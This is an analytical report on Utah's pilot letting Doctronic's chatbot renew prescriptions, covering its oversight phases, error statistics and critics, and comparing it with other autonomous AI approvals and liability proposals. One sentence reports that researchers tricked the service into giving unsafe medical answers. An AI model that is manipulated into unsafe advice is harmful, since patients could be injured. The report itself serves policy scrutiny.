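Doctronic, a New York company whose chatbot answers health questions, signed a regulatory mitigation agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025. Such an agreement temporarily relaxes specified rules for an AI company under state supervision. The terms, set out in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allow Doctronic's software to renew prescriptions that a doctor or other licensed prescriber has already written. The service went live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

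A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic compares the details with Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, to check whether the dose has changed. The software then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it must pass the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The software is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

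The original list had 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (Mello, 2026, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). It includes contraceptives and blood thinners. The state has since removed two drugs: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by blood test, and under the agreement the software must ask whether patients have had the appropriate tests.

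Doctors' review becomes lighter over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah had to approve each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor would review every renewal afterwards. After that, doctors would review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The state later tightened the first phase. Under the new terms, published in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance. The drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors will approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure pills would reveal little about blood thinners. But if a group had 250 renewals without a serious error, the 3/n rule would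 exclude only serious error rates above 1.2 per cent for that group.

Unlike approval in advance, the monthly samples in the last phase would catch errors only after patients had received their renewals. If the software handled 1,000 renewals a month and got 5 seriously wrong, a doctor who read a random 5 per cent would have a 77 per cent chance of seeing none of the 5. Over a year, the chance of missing all 60 would fall to about 5 per cent. Sampling would therefore probably reveal a steady fault within a year, if the doctor recognised it, but by then nearly all the affected patients would have had the wrong renewal.

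### Results from the first five months

The state published the first results in May 2026, while doctors were still approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The software referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought 69 per cent of these referrals were appropriate and the rest too cautious.

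When the first doctor wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable post on the blog Marginal Revolution, gives this figure first. At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 720 recommendations to renew. The first doctor would approve about 655 of them and the second about 43 of the remaining 65, leaving 22 that neither approved.

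The 97 per cent figure is biased upwards because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned. That review could raise the figure but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9 per cent of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83 per cent of the 720.

The software matched the first doctor's view in about 85 per cent of cases, compared with about 74 per cent for a rule that approved every request. The difference in unsafe approvals was probably larger. Approving everything would have let through about 258 requests per 1,000 on which a doctor wanted to know more, compared with 65 for the software.

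Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with one another. The comparison is sensible, but the sample was small, and the clinicians were Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each renewal from information the software had gathered.

Suppose a hospital doctor told a patient last week to stop taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, because of a kidney problem. The patient forgets to mention it, and the prescription network still lists the drug. The software recommends renewal, the reviewing doctor agrees, and the pilot counts the case as a success. The hospital's notes would have exposed the mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered making access to such records a condition of the pilot, but also considered that many ordinary renewals rely on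 little information. The slides for the board list improved health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In cases where its doctors and software disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Researchers tricked the service into giving unsafe answers, but the state judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

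### The 99.2 per cent figure

Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care video appointments as evidence that its software was ready. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) reported that the software's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. All of the researchers, including the company's two chief executives, belonged to Doctronic's research group.

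Of the 500 plans, 496 agreed and 4 did not. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of disagreement is about 0.2 to 1.9 per cent, so the rate could be as high as about 1 in 50.

The two plans were also not independent, because the software interviewed each patient first and the clinician received its notes before the video call. Clinicians who might otherwise have chosen a different plan could have followed the notes, as doctors did in the experiments on automation bias. OpenAI's GPT-4 then assessed whether the two plans were compatible, which is a loose test. It also scored how similarly a clinician would interpret the two sets of notes, and the average was only 6.1 out of 10.

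The software's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases. Plans can agree even when diagnoses differ, because many patients with a viral infection receive the same advice whatever the clinician calls it. A doctor reviewed 97 cases in which the model found no match. The doctor preferred the software's work in 35 and the clinician's in 9, thought the diagnoses were the same in 36, and could not decide in 17. This comparison was not blind, because the doctor could easily recognise the software's notes.

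Agreement also doesn't show that either plan was right. Both could have missed the same case of pneumonia, and the study compared notes without following patients to see who recovered.

Renewing a prescription also requires different judgements from treating the most common conditions in the study, sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, which usually pass in days or weeks. For a renewal, someone has to decide whether a drug that suited a patient last year still does, given their other medicines and recent tests. The study is reasonable evidence that the software can take a medical history and suggest ordinary treatment, but it is almost no evidence of how often the software would renew a drug that a patient should stop taking.

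### Patients who would otherwise go without

Doctronic's strongest argument is that many patients can't readily see a doctor. According to its proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of their area, and some rural counties have no primary care doctors. Someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and has to wait three weeks for an appointment may miss doses and risk a stroke. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributed about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes patients who can't afford the drug.

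In the New England Journal of Medicine, the law professors Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh pointed out that people stop taking medicines for many reasons, including price and side effects. Software can't lower the price of a drug or make its side effects bearable. Some patients could also get treatment without the software, since Doctronic itself offers video appointments with doctors in Utah for $39.

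The strength of the argument depends on how many of the service's users would otherwise go without treatment. A service might renew 1,000 prescriptions and get 10 seriously wrong, when doctors would have got 5 per 1,000 wrong. If 200 of these patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine, the service brings treatment to nearly 200 people and adds about 6 wrong renewals. If only 5 would have gone without, it prevents about 5 gaps in treatment and adds about 5 wrong renewals. In its three-month report, the state acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

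The comparison also depends on how carefully doctors handle renewals now. Doctronic's proposal claims that many are routine and that clinicians often renew a prescription without contacting the patient. If so, software that asks about side effects every time might be an improvement. Doctors' organisations describe a renewal as a fresh clinical decision. Both may be right, because Doctronic is describing what busy surgeries do and the doctors' organisations are describing what surgeries should do. Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning patients to the software or to their usual surgery, then counting missed doses, hospital visits and dangerous renewals in each group.

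### The medical board and other critics

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, adjust doses, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. They added that patients who renew without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

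The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

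That reply was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it didn't answer the board's main objection, because the first phase was meant to prepare for later ones in which no doctor would reassess the patient before a renewal. In June, Carney, the president of the American College of Physicians, and Tipton, the governor of its Utah chapter, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed they were safe.

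The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the suspension. It warned that doctors under pressure to work quickly might approve the software's recommendations without examining them, and asked regulators to require records of when doctors override it. It also argued that "generalized AI expertise" should not override a medical board's judgement, because the state's AI office understands technology policy but does not license doctors. Utah has partly conceded this point. The office now meets regularly with a working group from the board and has asked for its help in assessing about 40 new proposals.

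Gerke, Cohen and Parikh mainly objected that Utah may not have the power to allow this. Gerke explained in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that under federal law only a prescriber licensed by law can authorise a refill, which on a plain reading means a human. If the software counts as a medical device, it would normally also need review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which it does not appear to have had. A bill in Congress would allow AI to prescribe under certain conditions. The Utah office replies in its FAQ that its agreements affect only state law and do not change the FDA's powers.

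### The name on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor. According to the office's FAQ, this makes a practitioner accountable for each order. It may also help meet the federal rule that a licensed prescriber must authorise refills.

The agreement makes the doctor much less accountable than this suggests. The Division of Professional Licensing promises not to discipline a doctor whose only reliance on the software is being the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. Once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, the prescriber named on the bottle may never have seen the case, and the state has agreed not to punish them for it.

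This is fairer than blaming the doctor for a decision she took no part in, and it avoids what Elish called a moral crumple zone. But it also makes her name a weaker safeguard than an engineer's seal. A pharmacist can use her name to find someone to call, but the doctor doesn't have to check the case to protect her licence. The promise does not cover other unprofessional conduct, so a doctor who reviewed cases carelessly could probably still face discipline.

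The division will not pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic would then have to stop or face the ordinary penalties. Doctronic must also log every decision point in the software, which should help an investigator work out how a bad renewal happened.

Injured patients keep the right to sue. Doctronic's 2025 agreement required it to have adequate financial resources but did not mention insurance. The office now states that companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and that they may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. Doctronic claims to have the first malpractice policy of its kind, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Self-insurance protects patients less,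 because one fault repeated across thousands of renewals could exhaust a young company's funds. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a renewal.

### Utah's newer pilots

In October 2026 Utah announced three more clinical pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic by starting treatment. Its software examines a scan of the patient's face, grades their acne and prescribes one of eight creams or gels.

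For Nolla's first 100 patients, a doctor reviews each AI-written acne prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out. From then on, a doctor reviews at least 10 per cent each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubted that AI tools could meet the high standards needed to practise medicine alone. Nolla's chief executive argued that the likely side effects are only redness, dryness and peeling.

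The state seems to have learned from its dispute with the board. Nolla met the board before it received approval, and a doctor the board chose will oversee the reviews. The FAQ requires that, across hundreds of cases, software in pilots of this kind agree with doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. After a severe adverse event, the company must return to having doctors review everything. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has also brought in outside evaluators. These rules are stricter than Doctronic's original agreement, which listed what to measure but set no minimum rate of agreement with doctors.

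### A test for diabetic eye disease

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina and can cause blindness. It was the first medical AI system the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the program either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

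The maker had to test the program on the exact task it would be used for. In a trial at ten primary care sites, 819 people with diabetes had analysable results. Specialists at an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes to establish who had the disease. The program detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, or 87 per cent, and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others.

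It therefore missed 25 people who needed a specialist, a far worse rate than Doctronic's 0.8 per cent disagreement. But the evidence for the eye test is much stronger, because the trial checked the program's results against the state of patients' eyes, using images it had never seen. The FDA could weigh those 25 missed cases against the many people with diabetes who have no eye examination at all, but nobody can yet make the same comparison for Doctronic.

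The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the program's results when clinics use it as directed. The test remained uncommon despite this permission and insurance. By mid-2023, US insurers had received only about 15,000 claims for automated eye tests of this kind, although more than 35 million people in the country had diabetes.

### Driverless taxis

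Nobody approves each turn a driverless taxi makes, so the law has to decide who counts as the driver. In Texas it is the owner of the automated driving system, even if that owner is a company miles away. California police long had no way to ticket a car without a driver, but since July 2026 they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of the violation.

Waymo, the largest US operator, began with employees behind the wheel and needed permits before it could remove them. Its researchers later compared 56.7 million driverless miles with the record of human drivers in the same cities, and found 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury. The researchers had an interest in the result, and there were so few serious crashes that the estimate is very uncertain, but the comparison used actual harm on the roads where the cars operate. Deaths are harder to assess because US drivers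 cause only roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was safer.

California has also shown that a regulator can stop a whole fleet. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors gave up the taxi business the following year.

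### A law firm built around AI

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a firm that helps small businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software drafts reminders, formal demands and court documents. The argument about access applies here too, because a polite reminder costs £2 and many owners would write off a small debt rather than pay a solicitor's usual fee to pursue it.

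The regulator limited which tasks the software may do and how independently it may act. The system may not propose case law, so it cannot produce the kind of invented precedents that embarrassed the lawyers in London and Alabama. It needs the client's approval before each step, though a shopkeeper can more easily confirm that an invoice is unpaid than judge whether a claim is properly drafted. One of the founders, a solicitor, planned to check every document at first and later check only a sample.

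Named solicitors at Garfield remain answerable for everything its system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Utah promised not to penalise the doctor whose name is on a renewal, but the English regulator made no such promise to Garfield's solicitors, so they have a reason to keep checking enough samples. The regulator examined the firm's procedures before authorising it but published no error rate, so the permission depends more on the tasks being narrow and the firm being answerable than on measured accuracy.

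### What earned the permission

Sector-specific testing led to the eye test's authorisation and allowed Waymo to remove its drivers. Garfield relied mainly on limits and accountability. General capability mattered most for Doctronic, which used its urgent-care study to help argue that its software was ready for prescription renewals. But this only secured Doctronic a place in a supervised trial. Utah still required doctors to approve the first renewals in each group of medicines, which amounts to a sector-specific test carried out after launch.

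Each permission covers only specific tasks, not everything the system can do. Doctronic's software may discuss almost any illness with a patient, but the agreement allows it to renew only the listed drugs. Garfield's software could presumably draft a claim for £50,000, but it is not permitted to do so.

| Service | Who tested it | On what cases | Who can stop it | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
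| Doctronic | Its own researchers and doctors; the state has begun an independent review | 500 urgent-care appointments, then renewals that doctors approved in advance | Utah's AI policy office; possibly the FDA | The company, in court; the named doctor has protection from some discipline |
| Diabetic eye test | Its maker, with an independent centre grading the images | 819 people with diabetes in ordinary surgeries | The FDA | The maker, for use as directed |
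| Waymo's taxis | The company, using its own mileage and reported crashes | 56.7 million miles without a driver | State and federal transport regulators | The company |
| Garfield AI | The firm; the regulator examined its procedures | Small debt claims, with no published error rate | The Solicitors Regulation Authority | The firm and its named solicitors |

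## Legal proposals for who answers when no person decides

Utah's agreements with Doctronic and other companies are temporary, and each covers a single service. In autumn 2026, three American organisations published proposals for more general rules on medical AI, including systems that act before any clinician has looked at the case. None of the proposals has the force of law. The Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale started, proposes licensing the company that runs the system, much as states license doctors. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, proposes authorising a system for a particular function and dividing responsibility for any harm among those who could have prevented it. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposes keeping such systems under state supervision and making whoever controls them liable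 as a healthcare provider.

### Licensing the company

The Cicero Institute wrote its bill for any state legislature to adopt. Version 2.0, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), came out in August and contains the full terms. Version 2.1 followed on 25 September with the same main terms, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither state passed one. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members vote on model laws, has a draft of much the same bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

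The bill creates a new kind of healthcare provider that is a company, not a person. Whether the company needs a licence depends on what its system does and how dangerous the patient's condition is. It needs no licence for a system that only suggests treatments for a chronic illness, but it always needs one for a system that treats patients without human supervision. With the highest licence, the company could prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. It must have malpractice insurance, post a bond of at least $50,000 and name a doctor as medical director.

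The state has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the application needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once an officer has sworn that it meets the minimum requirements. The August text limits this automatic licence to 90 days. An ordinary provisional licence lasts two years, and the company then gets a full one if its system performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

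During the provisional period, the state may limit where the company works and how many patients it treats, or require doctors to review a set number of cases. But the limits on place and number don't apply to a consenting patient if a doctor attests that the patient lives in a shortage area or cannot see a suitable clinician in time. Nearly all of Utah's counties include a shortage area, so these limits might do little to restrain a company there. Any review requirement would still apply.

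New restrictions would be hard to pass because any general rule that materially narrows what AI providers may do needs six votes from a nine-member advisory board, so four members can block it. The governor appoints all nine and can remove them at any time. Four must be licensed health professionals, one represents the public, and four come from fields such as health technology, ethics and patient safety. The licensing director can still suspend a single company without the board's votes, but no other state board may restrict reliance on a licensed AI service. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act*, a summary with the same title as the bill, says the state's medical board would verify safety data before a company gets full access, but the bill's August text gives that decision to the licensing director.

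The bill treats verification as measuring results and comparing them with those of human professionals. The principle is sound, and few professionals could produce such figures for their own work. However, the bill lets the licensing director decide how many cases are enough, and much of the evidence would come from the company's own reports. A small provisional service might not treat enough patients in its two years to reveal errors that occur once in 1,000 cases.

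Investigators could also have trouble working out why one decision went wrong. The company must keep an unalterable copy of every version of its software for two years, so that the state can replay the logic used for a particular patient. But this duty doesn't cover components the company cannot access, which the bill says can include general-purpose language models. If a service is built on another developer's model, the state might be able to replay the rest of the software but not the model that made the decision.

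Cicero argues that patients already use chatbots that nobody licenses or insures, and that they would be better off with a service that has a legal duty to them. It compares AI providers with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also started under supervision. A viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, described in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, went further. It predicted that AI alone would probably do better at the thinking parts of medicine than doctors would, whether or not the doctors used AI. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the AI health company Curai, co-wrote the viewpoint and have a financial interest in its prediction. If the prediction is right, requiring a doctor's review could make care worse. Review did make some diagnoses worse in Google's test of supervising doctors.

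In Nonalgorithmic, Azra Bihorac objects that a doctor's licence binds a person who can be examined and asked to explain a choice, whereas this licence binds a company while software makes the decision. The medical director, the only doctor in the arrangement, is not automatically liable for the software's output. The bill also states that regulation must not protect the incomes of existing professions, but Bihorac points out that its cap on damages and two-thirds rule protect the incomes of AI companies.

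### Authorising a function

On 13 October, the AMA published its framework for AI that performs clinical functions. It uses the word "licensure" too, but a footnote defines this as authorisation to operate in a specific clinical capacity, not a licence to practise medicine. For example, a hospital might allow a system to renew statins but not to adjust insulin.

Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises the four questions that the framework asks healthcare providers to answer:

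1. What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
2. What evidence shows that it can perform this function, and what happens if it fails?
3. What may it do, and under whose oversight?
4. Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

Providers should revisit the second and third questions regularly, because a system's performance can change. The evidence should be stronger where failure would do more harm. It must also concern the function the system will perform, which makes this kind of verification closer to the diabetic eye test than to Doctronic's urgent-care study. But the framework is voluntary, and it assumes that whoever deploys the system can judge the evidence. A university hospital may have statisticians who can do this, but a three-doctor surgery will probably have to trust the seller.

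The AMA's liability brief followed on 29 October. It would assign accountability according to each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. Developers would answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. This avoids the moral crumple zone, because a doctor who never saw a case had no judgement to exercise and so would not answer for it.

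Contracts can undo that division. If a hospital has agreed to cover any claim against its software supplier, the hospital pays even when the software was at fault. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief targets such indemnification clauses.

In November the AMA's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, went further in doctors' favour. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will seek laws that protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or reject its advice. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the doctor, to be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient.

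There are good reasons for both policies. The mock-jury results, for example, give doctors a reason to fear overruling a model. But the AMA represents doctors, and its proposals would move liability from its members to other people. Fully protecting doctors who decline a model's advice would also protect a doctor who didn't bother to read a correct warning.

It is also unclear how much independence the AMA would accept for AI. A resolution put to the AMA (2026) in the spring called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the AMA adopted a policy requiring AI tools for diagnosis and prescribing to work within a physician-led team. The October framework leaves more room for independence because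 it allows authority and oversight to change with the evidence. In August, the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) said that patients will continue to depend on doctors for accountability that technology alone cannot provide. This is a fair claim about the model itself, but the company that owns the model can be sued and fined.

### Utah's definition of meaningful review

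On 24 November, Utah's AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. The office calls the text "not set in stone" and has asked for comments. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, the draft divides clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to. A directive system follows an approved written protocol and acts before a provider has seen its output. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes with no meaningful review.

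Review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five things that do not count:

1. Checking a sample of the outputs.
2. Checking an output after it has reached the patient.
3. Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
4. Letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it.
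5. Review by a clinician whose workload, time or information doesn't allow her to judge each output properly.

Under this definition, Doctronic's service has meaningful review only while doctors approve renewals in advance with enough time and information. Checking every renewal afterwards would not qualify, and neither would the monthly samples. The company could still run the later phases, because directive and integrated autonomous systems may operate under a regulatory mitigation agreement. The *Utah Code* already lets such an agreement reduce fines or give a company time to fix a violation. The draft would also bar these agreements from waiving malpractice liability.

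The fifth item matters most for ordinary hospitals because it would stop them from calling a rushed signature a review. But the draft, as Nonalgorithmic reports it, doesn't specify a number of cases or minutes, so a hospital that allows three minutes for each output cannot know whether it complies. The definition also covers the conditions of a review but not how many errors it catches. In the Pakistani trial of automation bias, doctors had about 12 minutes for each written case and could reject the AI's suggestions. Their review would probably have satisfied the draft, yet planted errors still lowered their scores considerably.

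If a clinician acted on a wrong AI output, the law would presume that she met the standard of care, as long as the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn this presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption wouldn't protect the hospital or the developer.

Under the draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself breach the standard of care. This gives a doctor who overrules a model less protection than the AMA wants. A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion starts with a presumption in her favour, but one who rejects a correct suggestion seems to have no such presumption. The draft could therefore add to the pressure on doctors to agree with the model.

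Anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician's review could be sued for malpractice as a healthcare provider. Controllers include the developer and anyone else with the formal or practical power to deploy, configure, steer, limit or shut down the system. An injured patient could claim the full damages from any of them. This would be a large change from Utah's ordinary negligence rule, under which each defendant pays only its own share.

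Hospitals would also have to record each AI tool's class, the version in use and the patients it is for. The record would have to state who may act on the tool's output, when a clinician must review it, whom to tell when the tool fails, and who is legally answerable. Like an engineer's seal, the record would identify who is responsible before anything goes wrong. California has moved in a similar direction. *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026) reports that new laws there make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, answer for AI used in patient care.

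Supporters of Utah's approach worry about a shortage of staff. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a hospital group that has agreed to test AI tools with the state, expects up to 40 per cent of today's providers to have retired by 2035. The same shortage makes it hard to find people to do meaningful review, and Nonalgorithmic asks who will do it all. If nobody can, hospitals will have to use fewer tools or accept liability for systems that act before anyone reviews their decisions.

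Federal policy may conflict with the draft. From 28 December, a federal rule will no longer require certified health-record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs, information Utah would want hospitals to obtain before using the tool. Senator Bill Cassidy has drafted a bill under which Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, would test paying for AI that performs clinical functions by itself.

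### A renewal that misses a drug interaction

Suppose a woman takes simvastatin for high cholesterol. Last week another doctor prescribed itraconazole for a fungal nail infection. Itraconazole stops the body from breaking down simvastatin, so the statin can build up, destroy muscle and damage the kidneys. The labels warn against combining them. The woman asks an AI service to renew her simvastatin, and no person reviews the request. The national prescription network lists the itraconazole, but the software misses it and renews the statin for 90 days. She is hospitalized with kidney damage. Her bills and lost wages come to $100,000, and a jury values her pain and suffering at $400,000.

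Utah's new agreement with August AI requires screening for possible drug interactions, according to Holland & Knight. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) gave interactions with newly added medicines as one reason why prescription renewals need individual judgement.

Under Cicero's bill, the patient sues the licensed company. Because she reasonably relied on its service, the company owes her the same duties a human provider would. She must prove that a reasonable provider would have noticed the itraconazole and that the renewal caused her injury. The first point should be easy to prove if the drug was on the list.

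If the company is still provisional and has substantially complied with the law, the bill would cap her compensation for pain and suffering at an amount each state chooses. With a cap of $250,000, she would receive $350,000 in total instead of $500,000. The cap would not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or reckless.

The company's insurer would pay first. The bill requires cover similar to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients, and gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example. That is plenty for one patient, but if the same fault injured 40 people who were each owed $350,000, the claims would total $14 million. A $3 million policy would cover about 21% of that, and the company would have to pay the rest. A regulator would therefore need to require far more insurance than one doctor carries.

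Under the bill, the medical director would not be liable merely because of her title, but she might be if she had carelessly approved a safety protocol that omitted interactions. The state could suspend or revoke the company's licence.

**The AMA's principles.** The patient would first have to find out what went wrong. If the software received the list but failed to compare the drugs, the developer should be liable. If a health system had never connected the software to the prescription network, or had switched off its interaction warnings, the health system should be liable. A doctor whose name was on the renewal but who never saw it should not be liable, because she had no chance to exercise judgement.

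Dividing responsibility this way is fair to the defendants but may be hard on the patient, who cannot see what happened inside either organisation. Suppose a court awarded her $500,000, found the developer 70 per cent responsible and the health system 30 per cent, and made each pay only its own share. If the developer was bankrupt, she would receive $150,000. The AMA's principles set out how to divide responsibility, but they don't give her a new right to sue or change what she must prove, so the result would depend on state law. If somebody enforced the framework, the AI system could lose its authority to renew statins but keep it for other drugs.

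Under Utah's draft, she could sue the developer as a provider, and probably anyone else who controlled the system. She would still have to prove malpractice, but she would not have to work out how to divide the blame. Nonalgorithmic notes that the text does not rule out treating a hospital that configured the system as a controller. If a court did so, the hospital would owe her the full $500,000 and have to recover the developer's part itself, which would give it a strong reason to investigate a developer's finances before buying.

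Treating a company as a provider can also help the company. Utah has long capped damages for pain and suffering at $450,000 in most malpractice cases. If controllers also count as providers under that cap, an injured patient with a larger claim would receive less from an AI company than under ordinary negligence law.

| | Cicero's bill | AMA's framework and brief | Utah's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
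| Whom does the patient sue? | The licensed company | Whoever could have prevented the error | Any controller of the system |
| What must she prove? | A reasonable provider would have caught the interaction, and the renewal caused the injury | Whatever state law requires, and probably which party was at fault | Malpractice, as against a human provider |
| Who pays? | The company and its insurer, perhaps with a cap | Each party for what it controlled | Any one controller, in full |
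| Who can lose permission? | The company | The system, for that function | The company, under its agreement; a hospital that breaks its own duties |

The patient's case would be harder to win if the itraconazole had not appeared on the network, perhaps because a hospital had dispensed it, and she had forgotten to mention it. Under Cicero's bill and Utah's draft, she would have to show that a reasonable provider would have asked a better question or checked the hospital's records. If a careful doctor would have made the same mistake, she would probably recover nothing. Both proposals would hold the company liable only if it was careless, as a professional would be, whereas some supporters of substitution propose strict liability.

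A pharmacist might still catch the interaction, because US pharmacies normally run their own interaction check before they dispense a drug. If the pharmacist ignored the warning, the patient could sue the pharmacy as well. Cicero's bill might make this check harder to strengthen, because it bars other licensing boards from restricting reliance on licensed AI services. A state pharmacy board probably could not require pharmacists to call a doctor before filling an AI's prescriptions.

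### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union instead bases liability on whether the product was defective. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date.

The directive settles a long argument by defining software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The maker of a component can be liable too, so a developer whose language model forms part of a prescription service could face a claim alongside the company that sells the service. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

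An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn after release affects its safety, so the manufacturer of Matthias's adaptive lift could not avoid liability simply because the lift had changed its own settings.

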